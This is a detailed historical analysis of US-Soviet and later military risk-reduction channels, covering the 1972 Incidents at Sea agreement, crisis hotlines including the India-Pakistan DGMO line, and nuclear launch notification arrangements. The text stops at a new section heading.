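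In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the landing ship Harlan County to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. Relations were poor because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. The Americans alleged that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between April 11 and 18 (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

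Under the 2008 instruction, an American crew in such a case first sends a short message with positions, speeds and the signals that the ships exchanged. Within 15 working days it sends a detailed report for the yearly meeting, including a timeline, a chart of both ships' movements and, if possible, video with part of its own ship in the foreground. Close-up photographs meant for intelligence analysts are less useful, because they leave out the wider scene. Headquarters can raise the matter with the other country's naval attaché straight away, and the instruction stresses that this is not a diplomatic protest.

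In 1980 Navy officials complained to the Soviet attaché, but two more incidents followed on April 20 and 26. The yearly meeting was due to open in Moscow on May 12, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. Civilians in the Pentagon had already considered delaying it or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponement because the Soviets might respond that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and because the meeting was the proper place to seek redress.

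Cifrino won, and the delegation went to Moscow and raised the complaints from the Harlan County. It declined the more lavish entertainment because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not carried out the invasion.

John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained at these meetings of a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". He also said that the Soviets had objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers, and that the US Navy had changed its procedures as a result. Satellites could not have shown the Americans which of their own manoeuvres worried Soviet bomber crews, so the meetings provided at least some information that neither side could easily have got elsewhere.

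### The fall from 100 incidents to 40

Pedrozo writes that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from one hundred a year to forty. His only source is a 2009 essay by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China. Pedrozo does not say who did the counting or what they counted.

The number of incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's 2017 book, reports that Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters. The book covers seven decades, but at a hundred a year the two navies would have reached that total in two and a half years, so the figure of one hundred must include many lesser events that Winkler left out. The US Navy asks crews to report anything that might violate the letter or spirit of the agreement, including some encounters that it considers safe and professional.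 Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, define an incident more narrowly, as an event that endangers a ship or people, or would do so if nobody corrected it. A crew that aimed an unloaded gun at another ship would break the agreement but might not cause an incident under this definition.

Reporting habits also affect the number of recorded incidents. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) said that crews were reporting too few incidents with Russia, which weakened the American position at the yearly meeting. It is hard to tell whether such habits raised or lowered the count in the 1970s. The agreement gave crews a list of violations to look for, which would tend to raise the number of reports. It also let captains sort out misunderstandings by signal, and some may then have seen no need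 to write a report.

Incidents might also have declined without the agreement. Redden and Saunders found that they fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before the agreement, and rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held a worldwide exercise with more than 200 ships. If the figure of one hundred comes from an unusually bad year, some improvement was likely anyway. American forces also left the Vietnam War in 1973, which reduced crowding in Asian waters. By then, the young Soviet captains also had more experience.

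Détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, could also explain an initial fall in incidents, but not a lasting one, because it was over by 1980. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". He was building up the American fleet to fight the Soviet navy and had no obvious reason to flatter it, although he gave no numbers and his own navy was a party to the agreement. His testimony makes it likely that the fall was real and lasted. It does not show that the agreement caused a 60 percent drop, and the figures of 100 and 40 are too poorly documented to support that claim.

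### Crises from 1973 to 1988

During the Middle East war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo notes that no serious incident occurred between the two navies and partly credits the agreement. The agreement may have helped, but both governments also had strong reasons to restrain their captains during such a dangerous month.

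The yearly meetings continued through the early 1980s, but with less hospitality. The Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, while in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. In 1982 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, barred the American delegation from overnight trips outside Moscow. Winkler nevertheless describes the talks from 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

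The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships got in the way of the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) quotes Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, on the American complaint, "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". Foley said that the Soviets then stopped. According to another American admiral, the Soviets discussed their conduct openly at the 1984 meeting and did all they could to restore confidence. This is better evidence than the calm of 1973 because the harassment stopped after a complaint under the agreement, though it depends on the memories of American officers.

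In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer who was there to observe Soviet forces under a postwar arrangement. The killing caused a bitter dispute between the two governments, but the naval agreement stayed in force. Lehman made his favourable remark about the number of incidents that same year.

In early 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful transit without the coastal state's permission. Two Soviet warships deliberately rammed them. The agreement could not have prevented this, since it does not apply in territorial waters and both governments had ordered their ships to act as they did. Griffiths argues that it still helped, because the captains could communicate during the encounter and admirals could discuss it frankly at the yearly meeting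 four months later.

At that meeting a Soviet admiral called the American voyage needlessly provocative. His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and later advised Washington to back off, according to *Incidents at Sea* (McKinney, 2019), another review of Winkler's book. In September 1989 the two governments settled the matter at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Moscow accepted the right of innocent passage, and Washington acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively. Relations were improving quickly by then, so the two governments might have reached that bargain without the admirals.

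### Low passes and missed meetings since 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 brought more NATO and Russian forces into the same waters, and close encounters increased. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said the US side had told the Russians at the next yearly meeting that such behaviour was "just not helpful". Russian aircraft kept making close passes. In February 2017 one passed within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter at more than 500 knots, and that November a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

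Pilots do not fly that close to a destroyer by mistake, and if a government wants the other side to feel threatened, hearing admirals explain the danger gives it no new reason to stop. Moscow may also have wanted something in return. Richard Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, suggests in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Washington was missing Russian signals about updating the agreement. In 2016, a senior member of the Russian parliament had complained that the agreement still set no minimum distances. Moss thinks the Americans should reconsider adding them, since radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure and sensors have reduced the need to spy up close.

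Accounts differ on how regularly the navies have met. Winkler wrote in 2016 that they had continued to meet every year, while Moss mentions breaks of several years. A caption in Winkler's article calls the 2012 meeting the fortieth annual review, which is correct only if the navies had met every year since 1973, but the caption writer may have confused the count with the agreement's fortieth anniversary. Stars and Stripes places the June 2016 meeting in Naples, while the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) places it in Moscow. Moscow is more likely because the two countries take turns as host and the next meeting was in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017.

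The U.S. and Russian navies met again in Washington in 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). The pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. They met again in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Any break of several years before Moss wrote therefore probably fell between 2012 and 2016, around the time of the Crimean crisis.

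It is unclear whether the two navies have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Twelve days after the invasion, the US Navy was still asking its commanders for reports to use at the next yearly meeting. In February 2026, the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in autumn 2021, before the invasion, according to European Pravda's *US and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military dialogue* (2026). The 1972 agreement remains in place, and the US Navy's 2021 instruction on how to carry it out was still current in 2026.

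### Letting officers run the channel

Winkler and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who in 1985 called the agreement a quiet success for arms control, both attribute much of its durability to its design. Winkler particularly emphasizes the yearly meetings and the use of naval attachés instead of diplomats. Officers who have handled ships can look at a chart of two ships' tracks and see which one caused the danger. Diplomats also attend the meetings. According to Griffiths, a State Department adviser said after one especially sensitive session that he was "utterly amazed" by how frank and objective the officers had been.

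The first meeting, in Washington in May 1973, shaped the tone of later ones. Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation to show no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. The luggage of his Soviet counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, had missed its connecting flight. When Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty.

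Privacy also helps, because an admiral can admit in a closed meeting that one of his captains behaved badly without embarrassing his government. Winkler reports that the Soviets did sometimes admit fault. Publicity would have made each admission a political defeat. The agreement also gives both navies the same duties, which was easier to arrange once both were spying at sea, and it requires neither to give up ships or weapons.

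The agreement also doesn't need inspectors, so it avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A crew can see whether an aircraft is diving at its ship and can film the pass as evidence.

There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The Soviet navy was the junior service at home, and no other Soviet service had such a link with its American counterpart. The navy may have protected the agreement largely to preserve its own standing, a motive other militaries might not share. Pedrozo, who opposes a similar agreement with China, warns that such prestige can help a rival's navy win a larger budget. Officers on the two sides may also come to sympathise with each other more than their governments would like. In 1988 Mustin recommended a change to his own government's practice, though civilians had to decide on it.

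The history also comes largely from the American side. McKinney observes that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American figure but used virtually no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers thought the agreement had restrained the Americans, or whether they believed the Americans were nearly always at fault.

### The 1989 agreement and the copies

Armies and air forces had no equivalent agreement until the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a similar forum for dangerous encounters on land and in territorial waters. A working group of American and Soviet officers met six times between October 1988 and May 1989 and drafted a text modelled on the naval one. Crowe and the chief of the Soviet general staff signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities in Moscow on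 June 12, 1989, and it took effect in January 1990.

The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities deals with four dangers: forces that stray into the other country's territory by mistake or in distress, hazardous use of lasers, interference with command networks, and disruption of operations in areas that the two sides have marked for special caution. It also provides agreed radio procedures, and defence attachés pass on information about incidents. The officers needed only eight months to draft it, partly because they had the 1972 agreement as a model. Relations were also much warmer than in 1968, so the speed of the talks is weak evidence of what bitter rivals could achieve.

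Other navies copied the 1972 agreement. By 1996 Russia had similar agreements with eleven more countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Norway, South Korea and Japan. In 1994 Arab states and Israel also agreed on a regional text.

Denmark had no incidents-at-sea agreement with Russia. In September 2026 a Russian corvette in the Baltic fired two red flares towards a Danish military helicopter. Three months earlier, according to the Russian embassy in Copenhagen, another Danish helicopter had come within ten metres of a Russian warship. In October the embassy said that Denmark had refused even to discuss an agreement that Moscow had offered several times (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). Russia's agreements with many other NATO members remain in force despite the war in Ukraine. Hostile governments seem to find it easier to keep a channel they set up in better times than to open a new one.

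## Emergency lines between rivals: when they were used and when they stayed silent

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Moscow-Washington hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, while relations were still poor. But setting up a line is easier than using it, and several such lines have stayed silent for long periods at dangerous moments.

### From telegrams to teletype

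During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to each other mainly through their embassies. Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962, which proposed a way to end the crisis, took nearly twelve hours to reach the State Department from the US embassy in Moscow. In Washington, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, relied on a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle to collect his coded telegrams. When Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles, Moscow broadcast his reply on the radio to save time.

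The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Both governments proposed it in 1962, but as one item in broad disarmament plans. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), Washington and Moscow moved the idea into bilateral talks after the crisis and reached agreement within about six months.

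According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the memorandum the two governments signed in Geneva on June 20, 1963, required each to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and there was also a radio circuit. Each side supplied the other with teletype machines, which printed typed messages.

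The line has always carried written messages rather than phone calls. Its designers worried that leaders who spoke directly might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or decide too fast, and that interpreters might make mistakes. A written message gave the reader time to think. Electrospaces (2012) reports that fax machines replaced the teletypes in 1988 and that the two sides have exchanged secure e-mail since 2008.

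### June 1967

The Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours was the first crisis in which the superpowers used the hotline, and it is still the only one whose hotline messages scholars can easily read. Neither superpower used it in the three weeks before the war, while Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged letters in late May through ordinary diplomatic channels. They began using the hotline only on June 5, several hours after the fighting started.

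Kosygin's first message is marked 7:47 a.m. Washington time. The defense secretary telephoned Johnson about it ten minutes later, according to the LBJ Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. Johnson approved a reply at 8:47. American operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow had it at 8:59, according to the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Transmission took two minutes, compared with most of a day in 1962. Almost all the delay came from people deciding what to write.

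The message arrived quickly but contained little information. Kosygin expressed a general wish for peace and hinted that Washington should restrain Israel. Both points could have waited a few hours for an ambassador to deliver them. He mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had also been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted the text before the war and sent it to gain time for its Arab allies. They concede that Moscow may not have known about the wider fighting.

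On June 6 the diplomats moved faster than their leaders. The Soviet leadership decided overnight to call for a ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines, but did not send the message for about ten hours. Before Johnson next wrote to Kosygin that evening, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations had accepted a simple ceasefire. Washington took this offer, which it preferred to Kosygin's. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in another State Department document that Kosygin "now wanted to get away from" the ceasefire resolution.

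An angry remark from Johnson that day did more good. Soviet newspapers were claiming that American aircraft were fighting alongside Israel, and diplomats had already complained, with little effect. Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials then asked the crews of their own ships in the Mediterranean, who confirmed that no American planes had taken part, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept arguing against an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

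The best case for the hotline comes from June 8, 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship Liberty by mistake. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet crews could see them take off and might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the planes were going only to investigate, which radar could not have shown. He approved the message at 11:00, and it reached Moscow at 11:25, according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Kosygin learned of the attack from this message, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

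Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten Johnson. Israel was advancing into Syria, and he warned that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". He wrote that the superpowers might come "into a clash, which may lead to a grave catastrophe". The two men exchanged six messages over the next three hours or so. Without making threats, Johnson replied that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to take Damascus, and he asked Kosygin to calm the Syrians. Kosygin replied that he had just been in touch with Damascus. The fighting ended that day.

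It is hard to tell how much the messages contributed. Johnson also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, a riskier signal than anything he wrote, and Israel had nearly achieved its aims. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed Americans. They also point out a risk of fast exchanges. On June 10 a Soviet intelligence officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, the leaders' exchange had already made the question moot. If that exchange had gone badly, the Soviet leadership would have had to act without the answer.

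### After 1967

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. The public knows much less about the later ones. In October 1973, during another Middle East war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The most dangerous message of that crisis did not go over the hotline. Dobrynin telephoned Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, on the night of October 24 and read him a letter in which Brezhnev threatened to act alone if Washington would not act with him. American forces around the world went on higher alert within hours.

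President Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Brezhnev rejected the demand. The line worked, but Moscow had invaded deliberately, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

### The Tuesday call between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have had a telephone line between their directors general of military operations (DGMOs), the generals who run each army's operations from headquarters, since about 1971. According to Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025), the line came out of the 1971 war and was modelled on the Moscow-Washington link. Unlike that link, it carries voice, and officers use it every week.

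An Indian major or lieutenant colonel is always on duty beside the military hotline to Pakistan, officials told Rahul Singh of the Hindustan Times. When the officer lifts the receiver, a phone rings 700 kilometres away in Rawalpindi, where a Pakistani duty officer answers. The two sides talk every Tuesday at 10 a.m., mostly about activity along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The calls have continued through every crisis, according to *The All-Weather Hotline*, an article in the Indian magazine *Open*.

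Sethi (2024), in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*, describes several uses of the military line between India and Pakistan. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control near Kargil, and the Indian army deliberately kept talking while it fought to push them out. V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, wrote that the calls helped him follow how Pakistani thinking changed. At first the Pakistani side pretended to know nothing about the intrusion, but it began to discuss defusing the situation once India used air power. After the politicians agreed on a withdrawal, the generals used the line to arrange it. They used it again in October 2011, when bad weather sent an Indian helicopter into Pakistani territory. In 2021 it helped them reach a ceasefire in Kashmir that lasted about four years, longer than similar understandings in 2003, 2013 and 2018.

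The prime ministers of India and Pakistan have had their own hotline since 1989, but its record of use is much thinner. India's prime minister called his counterpart on it during the Kargil fighting. In the crisis of 2019, when the two air forces bombed each other's territory, Pakistan's prime minister wanted to talk but sent word through diplomats instead. Unlike a routine call between duty officers, a call between prime ministers makes news, and each has to consider how voters will react.

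### Four days in May 2025

On May 7, 2025, India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had contacted his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes to explain them and that the Pakistanis had brusquely turned him down. Four days of missile and drone attacks followed.

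The line was used again at 3:35 p.m. on May 10, when Ghai and Major General Kashif Abdullah agreed to stop all firing and air intrusions from 5 p.m. India then used it to complain of violations, which Pakistan denied, according to Nukta, a Pakistani news site. Ghai and Abdullah spoke again on May 12 about keeping the border calm.

The generals had help in ending the fighting. President Trump announced the ceasefire, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* judges that the United States was the most effective outside government. Crisis Group (2025) also credits Britain, Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states. Politicians made the big decisions, as *The All-Weather Hotline* acknowledges. But once they had decided, two armies firing along a long front needed to stop at the same minute. Foreign mediators had no quick way to arrange that, but the DGMOs could do it in one call.

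The line may also have made the ceasefire easier for India to accept. Trump's claim to have mediated annoyed India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, whereas a call between two generals looked like an arrangement between the two countries. Even so, each government cared about who had asked for it. According to *India, Pakistan DGMOs talk on hotline for border calmness restoration*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, India had halted its operation "at Pakistan's request". A government has a reason not to call if it expects its rival to publicise the call in this way.

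### A missile nobody meant to fire

On March 9, 2022, a BrahMos cruise missile took off from India and came down in Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India did not publicly admit the launch until two days later, when it blamed a technical malfunction.

Hotlines are meant for events like this. The two governments had agreed in 2004 to set up a line between their foreign ministries, partly to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. The DGMOs' phone was also working. As far as is publicly known, neither side used any of these lines about the missile. Sethi, an Indian nuclear specialist, considers a call from either side "common-sense action".

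India's silence is understandable, though hard to defend. An officer who learns that a missile has gone astray may not know at first where it will land or why it was launched. He would also need permission to admit the mistake to an enemy, and getting it takes time that the other side does not have. An advance agreement to report such accidents within minutes would leave less of the decision to him.

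Pakistan did not retaliate. That could mean the call was unnecessary, since Pakistani radar crews tracked a single missile and their commanders chose to wait. It could also mean that India was lucky in when the missile was fired and where it landed. During the fighting of May 2025, the same missile would have looked like one more attack.

### Syria and Ukraine

In September 2015 Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria, where an American-led coalition was already flying. The American and Russian militaries signed a memorandum on air safety that October and opened a line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian air base in Syria. Relations were bad because of Crimea, but both sides had pilots in the same small airspace every day and neither wanted a collision.

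In April 2017 the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. American officers used the line to warn the Russians on the base beforehand. Russia then suspended the memorandum in protest, but restored it within about a month. By that summer American officers were describing several calls a day. Russia announced another suspension in June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian aircraft, but the Americans reported that the two sides were still talking. Apparently Russia could suspend the memorandum in public protest while its officers kept answering the phone.

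In February 2018, fighters including Russian mercenaries attacked a base near Deir ez-Zor that held American troops. The Americans called the Russian command, which replied that the attackers were not its people. This was true in a narrow sense, but it left out the most important fact, that some of them were Russian. American aircraft then killed many of the attackers. The emergency line helped keep the Russian and American armed forces from fighting each other.

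The line for Ukraine has been used much less than the one for Syria. Washington and Moscow opened it on March 1, 2022, a week after the Russian invasion, between the US European Command in Germany and the Russian defence ministry. By late November 2022 the Americans had used it once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure, an American official told Reuters. The difference is mostly that American pilots were not flying over Ukraine, so the two militaries had little to coordinate from day to day. The small number of calls need not mean that the line failed.

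The line had little to do with the Black Sea, however, where US and Russian aircraft did meet. In March 2023 the US military ditched a Reaper drone there after, it said, a Russian fighter struck the propeller. Russia denied any contact. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, which was quick for governments on such bad terms, but the drone had already sunk.

### Abu Dhabi, February 2026

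Occasional calls such as the one about the drone continued after the regular high-level dialogue stopped, but they had no agreed schedule or list of counterparts. The two sides agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore the dialogue, when General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American and NATO forces in Europe, met senior Russian officers during talks on ending the war in Ukraine. According to The Washington Times (2026), the revived channel lets him, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other American commanders speak regularly with Gerasimov and his staff.

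The United States and Russia agreed to restore their military dialogue after their presidents had already started talking. AP's *US and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026) presents the deal as another sign of warming relations under Trump. Russia remained hostile toward Ukraine, however, and was attacking its power grid that same week.

There is little public information about how often commanders have used it since. In November 2026 Grynkewich told the Italian newspaper La Stampa that he did not expect a conflict soon and that open channels help prevent misunderstandings. Russia and NATO as a whole have fewer ways to communicate. They closed most of their missions to each other in October 2021, and Moscow told the alliance to deal with the Russian ambassador in Belgium. Alexander Grushko, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti in October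 2026 that an emergency channel still exists and that "when necessary, we use it". A month later Jared Kushner, Trump's envoy, argued that after the war Europe would need emergency hotlines with Russia that nobody could cut off, Kommersant reported. It is not obvious how anyone could build such a hotline, because no technical arrangement can ensure that commanders answer it.

### What makes people pick up

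Britain's experience with Russia shows that an emergency line can work and still be of limited use. In early 2022, a retired officer at the defence ministry in London tested a line to a Russian operations centre every day. The line still exists, according to the Times report translated by InoSMI, though the two sides use it less. John Foreman, a former British attaché in Moscow, doubts that it can replace direct contact between senior officers, which Gerasimov still refuses. An officer on shift can report that a ship has lost steering but cannot promise that the navy will stay away from an aircraft carrier.

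Moscow has sometimes been willing to talk. In autumn 2022 the Russian defence ministry asked for a call between Gerasimov and Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of the British armed forces, according to the UK government's *Statement on the Chief of the Defence Staff’s call* (2022). Gerasimov wanted to raise allegations about Ukrainian plans, which Radakin rejected. Both men agreed that keeping channels open was important, but they did not speak again. Russian commanders apparently agree to talk when it suits them.

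Western governments have done the same. Trump and Putin spoke in February 2025, the first contact between US and Russian presidents in three years, according to Kyiv Post. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, complained that the previous US administration had cut off high-level contacts to "punish and humiliate Russia". Governments that regard talking as a reward will tend to withhold it when relations are worst. Foreman argues, against British critics, that a frank conversation with an adversary is not weakness.

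Fixed appointments avoid some of this. Neither army loses face by making the Tuesday call, and a missed call is itself a warning. Regular use also lets each side confirm that the equipment works and that the caller is genuine. The importance of the second check became clear after the Mumbai terrorist attacks of 2008, when a hoaxer posing as a senior Indian politician got through to Pakistan's leadership and caused real alarm. Sethi blames the lack of predictable procedures and warns that AI brings new risks of this kind.

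Personal acquaintance probably helps too, as it did for the admirals who reviewed incidents at sea, but there is little evidence of this from emergency lines. The duty officers in Delhi and Rawalpindi change constantly, and most never meet. Their line seems to rely heavily on training and routine, which don't help when commanders forbid officers to answer. That is also the usual complaint about the Chinese-American defence telephone link.

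### Would they have talked anyway?

Sceptics can reply that leaders who want to talk will find a way, and that others will ignore any line they are given. Much of the record supports them. Brezhnev sent his gravest warning of 1973 through an ambassador. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump and Putin discuss Iran and Ukraine in first phone call* (2026) reports that the two leaders talked for an hour in March 2026 at the White House's request. They talked again in April, for ninety minutes, at Russia's request. Mediators carried messages between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

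Improvised contact is less reliable than these examples suggest. In January 2025 Jonathan Powell, Britain's national security adviser, telephoned Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov, hoping to open a confidential channel. The conversation went badly and led to nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Confirms Failed Backchannel Contact With U.K. Security Adviser* (2025). Powell had no standing arrangement that obliged anyone to call him back.

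The objection also concerns negotiation, where a day's delay rarely matters. Johnson's message about the Liberty was useful because it arrived while the aircraft were in the air. If he had first needed to find a willing intermediary, the Soviet navy would have had to guess the aircraft's purpose. So a line helps most in accidents, when the two sides have only minutes and don't yet dispute the facts, and helps little when one side is doing harm on purpose. The March 2022 missile is a difficulty for this view, because it was an accident and neither side used the lines.

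These judgements rest on a small and lopsided sample. Governments keep most messages on these lines secret and have reasons to publicise the calls that went well. Historians have no full Soviet record of June 1967, and when a war does not happen, no document shows which message, if any, prevented it.

Incident counts do not settle the matter either. Foley (2021), in *Findings*, tracked publicly known encounters between Russian and NATO forces from 2014 to 2019 for Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. She found no noticeable immediate rise in incidents after governments abandoned existing agreements. This is a reason not to assume that every lost agreement immediately increases the danger. It is weaker evidence about hotlines, because a line that matters for a few hours in a decade would hardly affect yearly totals.

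## Launch notices, site lists and inspections

Unlike emergency lines, some channels require each side to send certain information at set times, such as a day before every missile test or once a year. A few also let the other side's officers carry out inspections. Some of these arrangements have outlasted related treaties, but the European system of notices and inspections broke down when Ukraine most needed it.

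### A message desk for Washington and Moscow

In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. (Warner had signed the naval agreement of 1972.) The two sides would also use the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and keep in touch during incidents of nuclear terrorism. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to study the idea, and their governments signed an agreement on September 15, 1987.

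The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that opened in April 1988 were more modest. The American centre, in the State Department, and the Russian one, in the defence ministry, mainly exchange the notices that other agreements require. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the American delegation proposed wider functions, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. These reports count against the suspicion of some American commentators that the Reagan administration shrank the plan to limit Congress's influence.

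The two centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. The American centre had sent and received 15,000 by its tenth anniversary, and it later handled more than 25,000 under New START alone. It now serves 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners. Its staff test the Moscow link every two hours by contacting the person at the other end, so they would learn quickly if nobody was there. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that none of these numbers shows that the danger of nuclear war has fallen.

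They rely mainly on two episodes. The first was on September 11, 2001, when the United States put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks, and Russian commanders might have wondered why. The usual military link was down because a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon. According to Time, only one line to Moscow still worked. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell the Russian defence ministry about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". Satellites might have shown the alert, but not the reason for it. Relations were good at the time, though, and Russia would probably have believed the same message from an ambassador.

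In January 1995 Russian radar crews picked up a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be an American missile. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases they would use to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Moscow centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, but someone there would still have had to pass the notice on to the radar crews.

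### The launch agreement of 1988

Before 1988, Washington and Moscow had to announce only some of their long-range missile tests. A 1971 agreement covered missiles that would fly beyond national territory towards the other country. A 1972 naval agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft about danger zones at sea, but the warnings did not have to mention a missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of more launches, but it never took effect.

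Reagan proposed notices for all such launches in 1982, and negotiators added them to the draft of START, a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals. In May 1988 the United States suggested putting the notices in a separate agreement. The foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on May 31, three years before START was ready.

The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives the full text, which has only six short articles. It covers intercontinental ballistic missiles and ballistic missiles launched from submarines. Suppose the US Air Force plans to test one from California on a Tuesday:

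1. At least 24 hours ahead, the Washington centre sends Moscow the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should fall.
2. The notice stays valid for four days, counting from the planned date. If fog delays the launch until Thursday, or the Air Force cancels it, Washington does not have to send anything more.
3. If the delay runs past the four days, Washington has to send a new notice.

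The sender describes the impact area by giving the corners of a zone or the centre and radius of a circle, and can make the area as large as it likes. For a submarine launch, it needs to name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which avoids revealing the submarine's position. The agreement does not require either side to name the type of missile, explain the test or admit inspectors. It has no end date, and either government can leave on 12 months' notice.

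These terms give a radar crew enough information to recognise a test. A false notice would be poor cover for an attack, because a missile on its way to Moscow would soon leave the expected path. The long window is a weakness, since the crew does not know the hour of the launch. The agreement also leaves out cruise missiles, shorter-range ballistic missiles and ordinary space rockets, even though a research rocket caused the false alarm of 1995.

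A companion agreement of 1989 requires each side to announce one major exercise with heavy bombers a year, at least 14 days ahead.

### How the notices outlived New START

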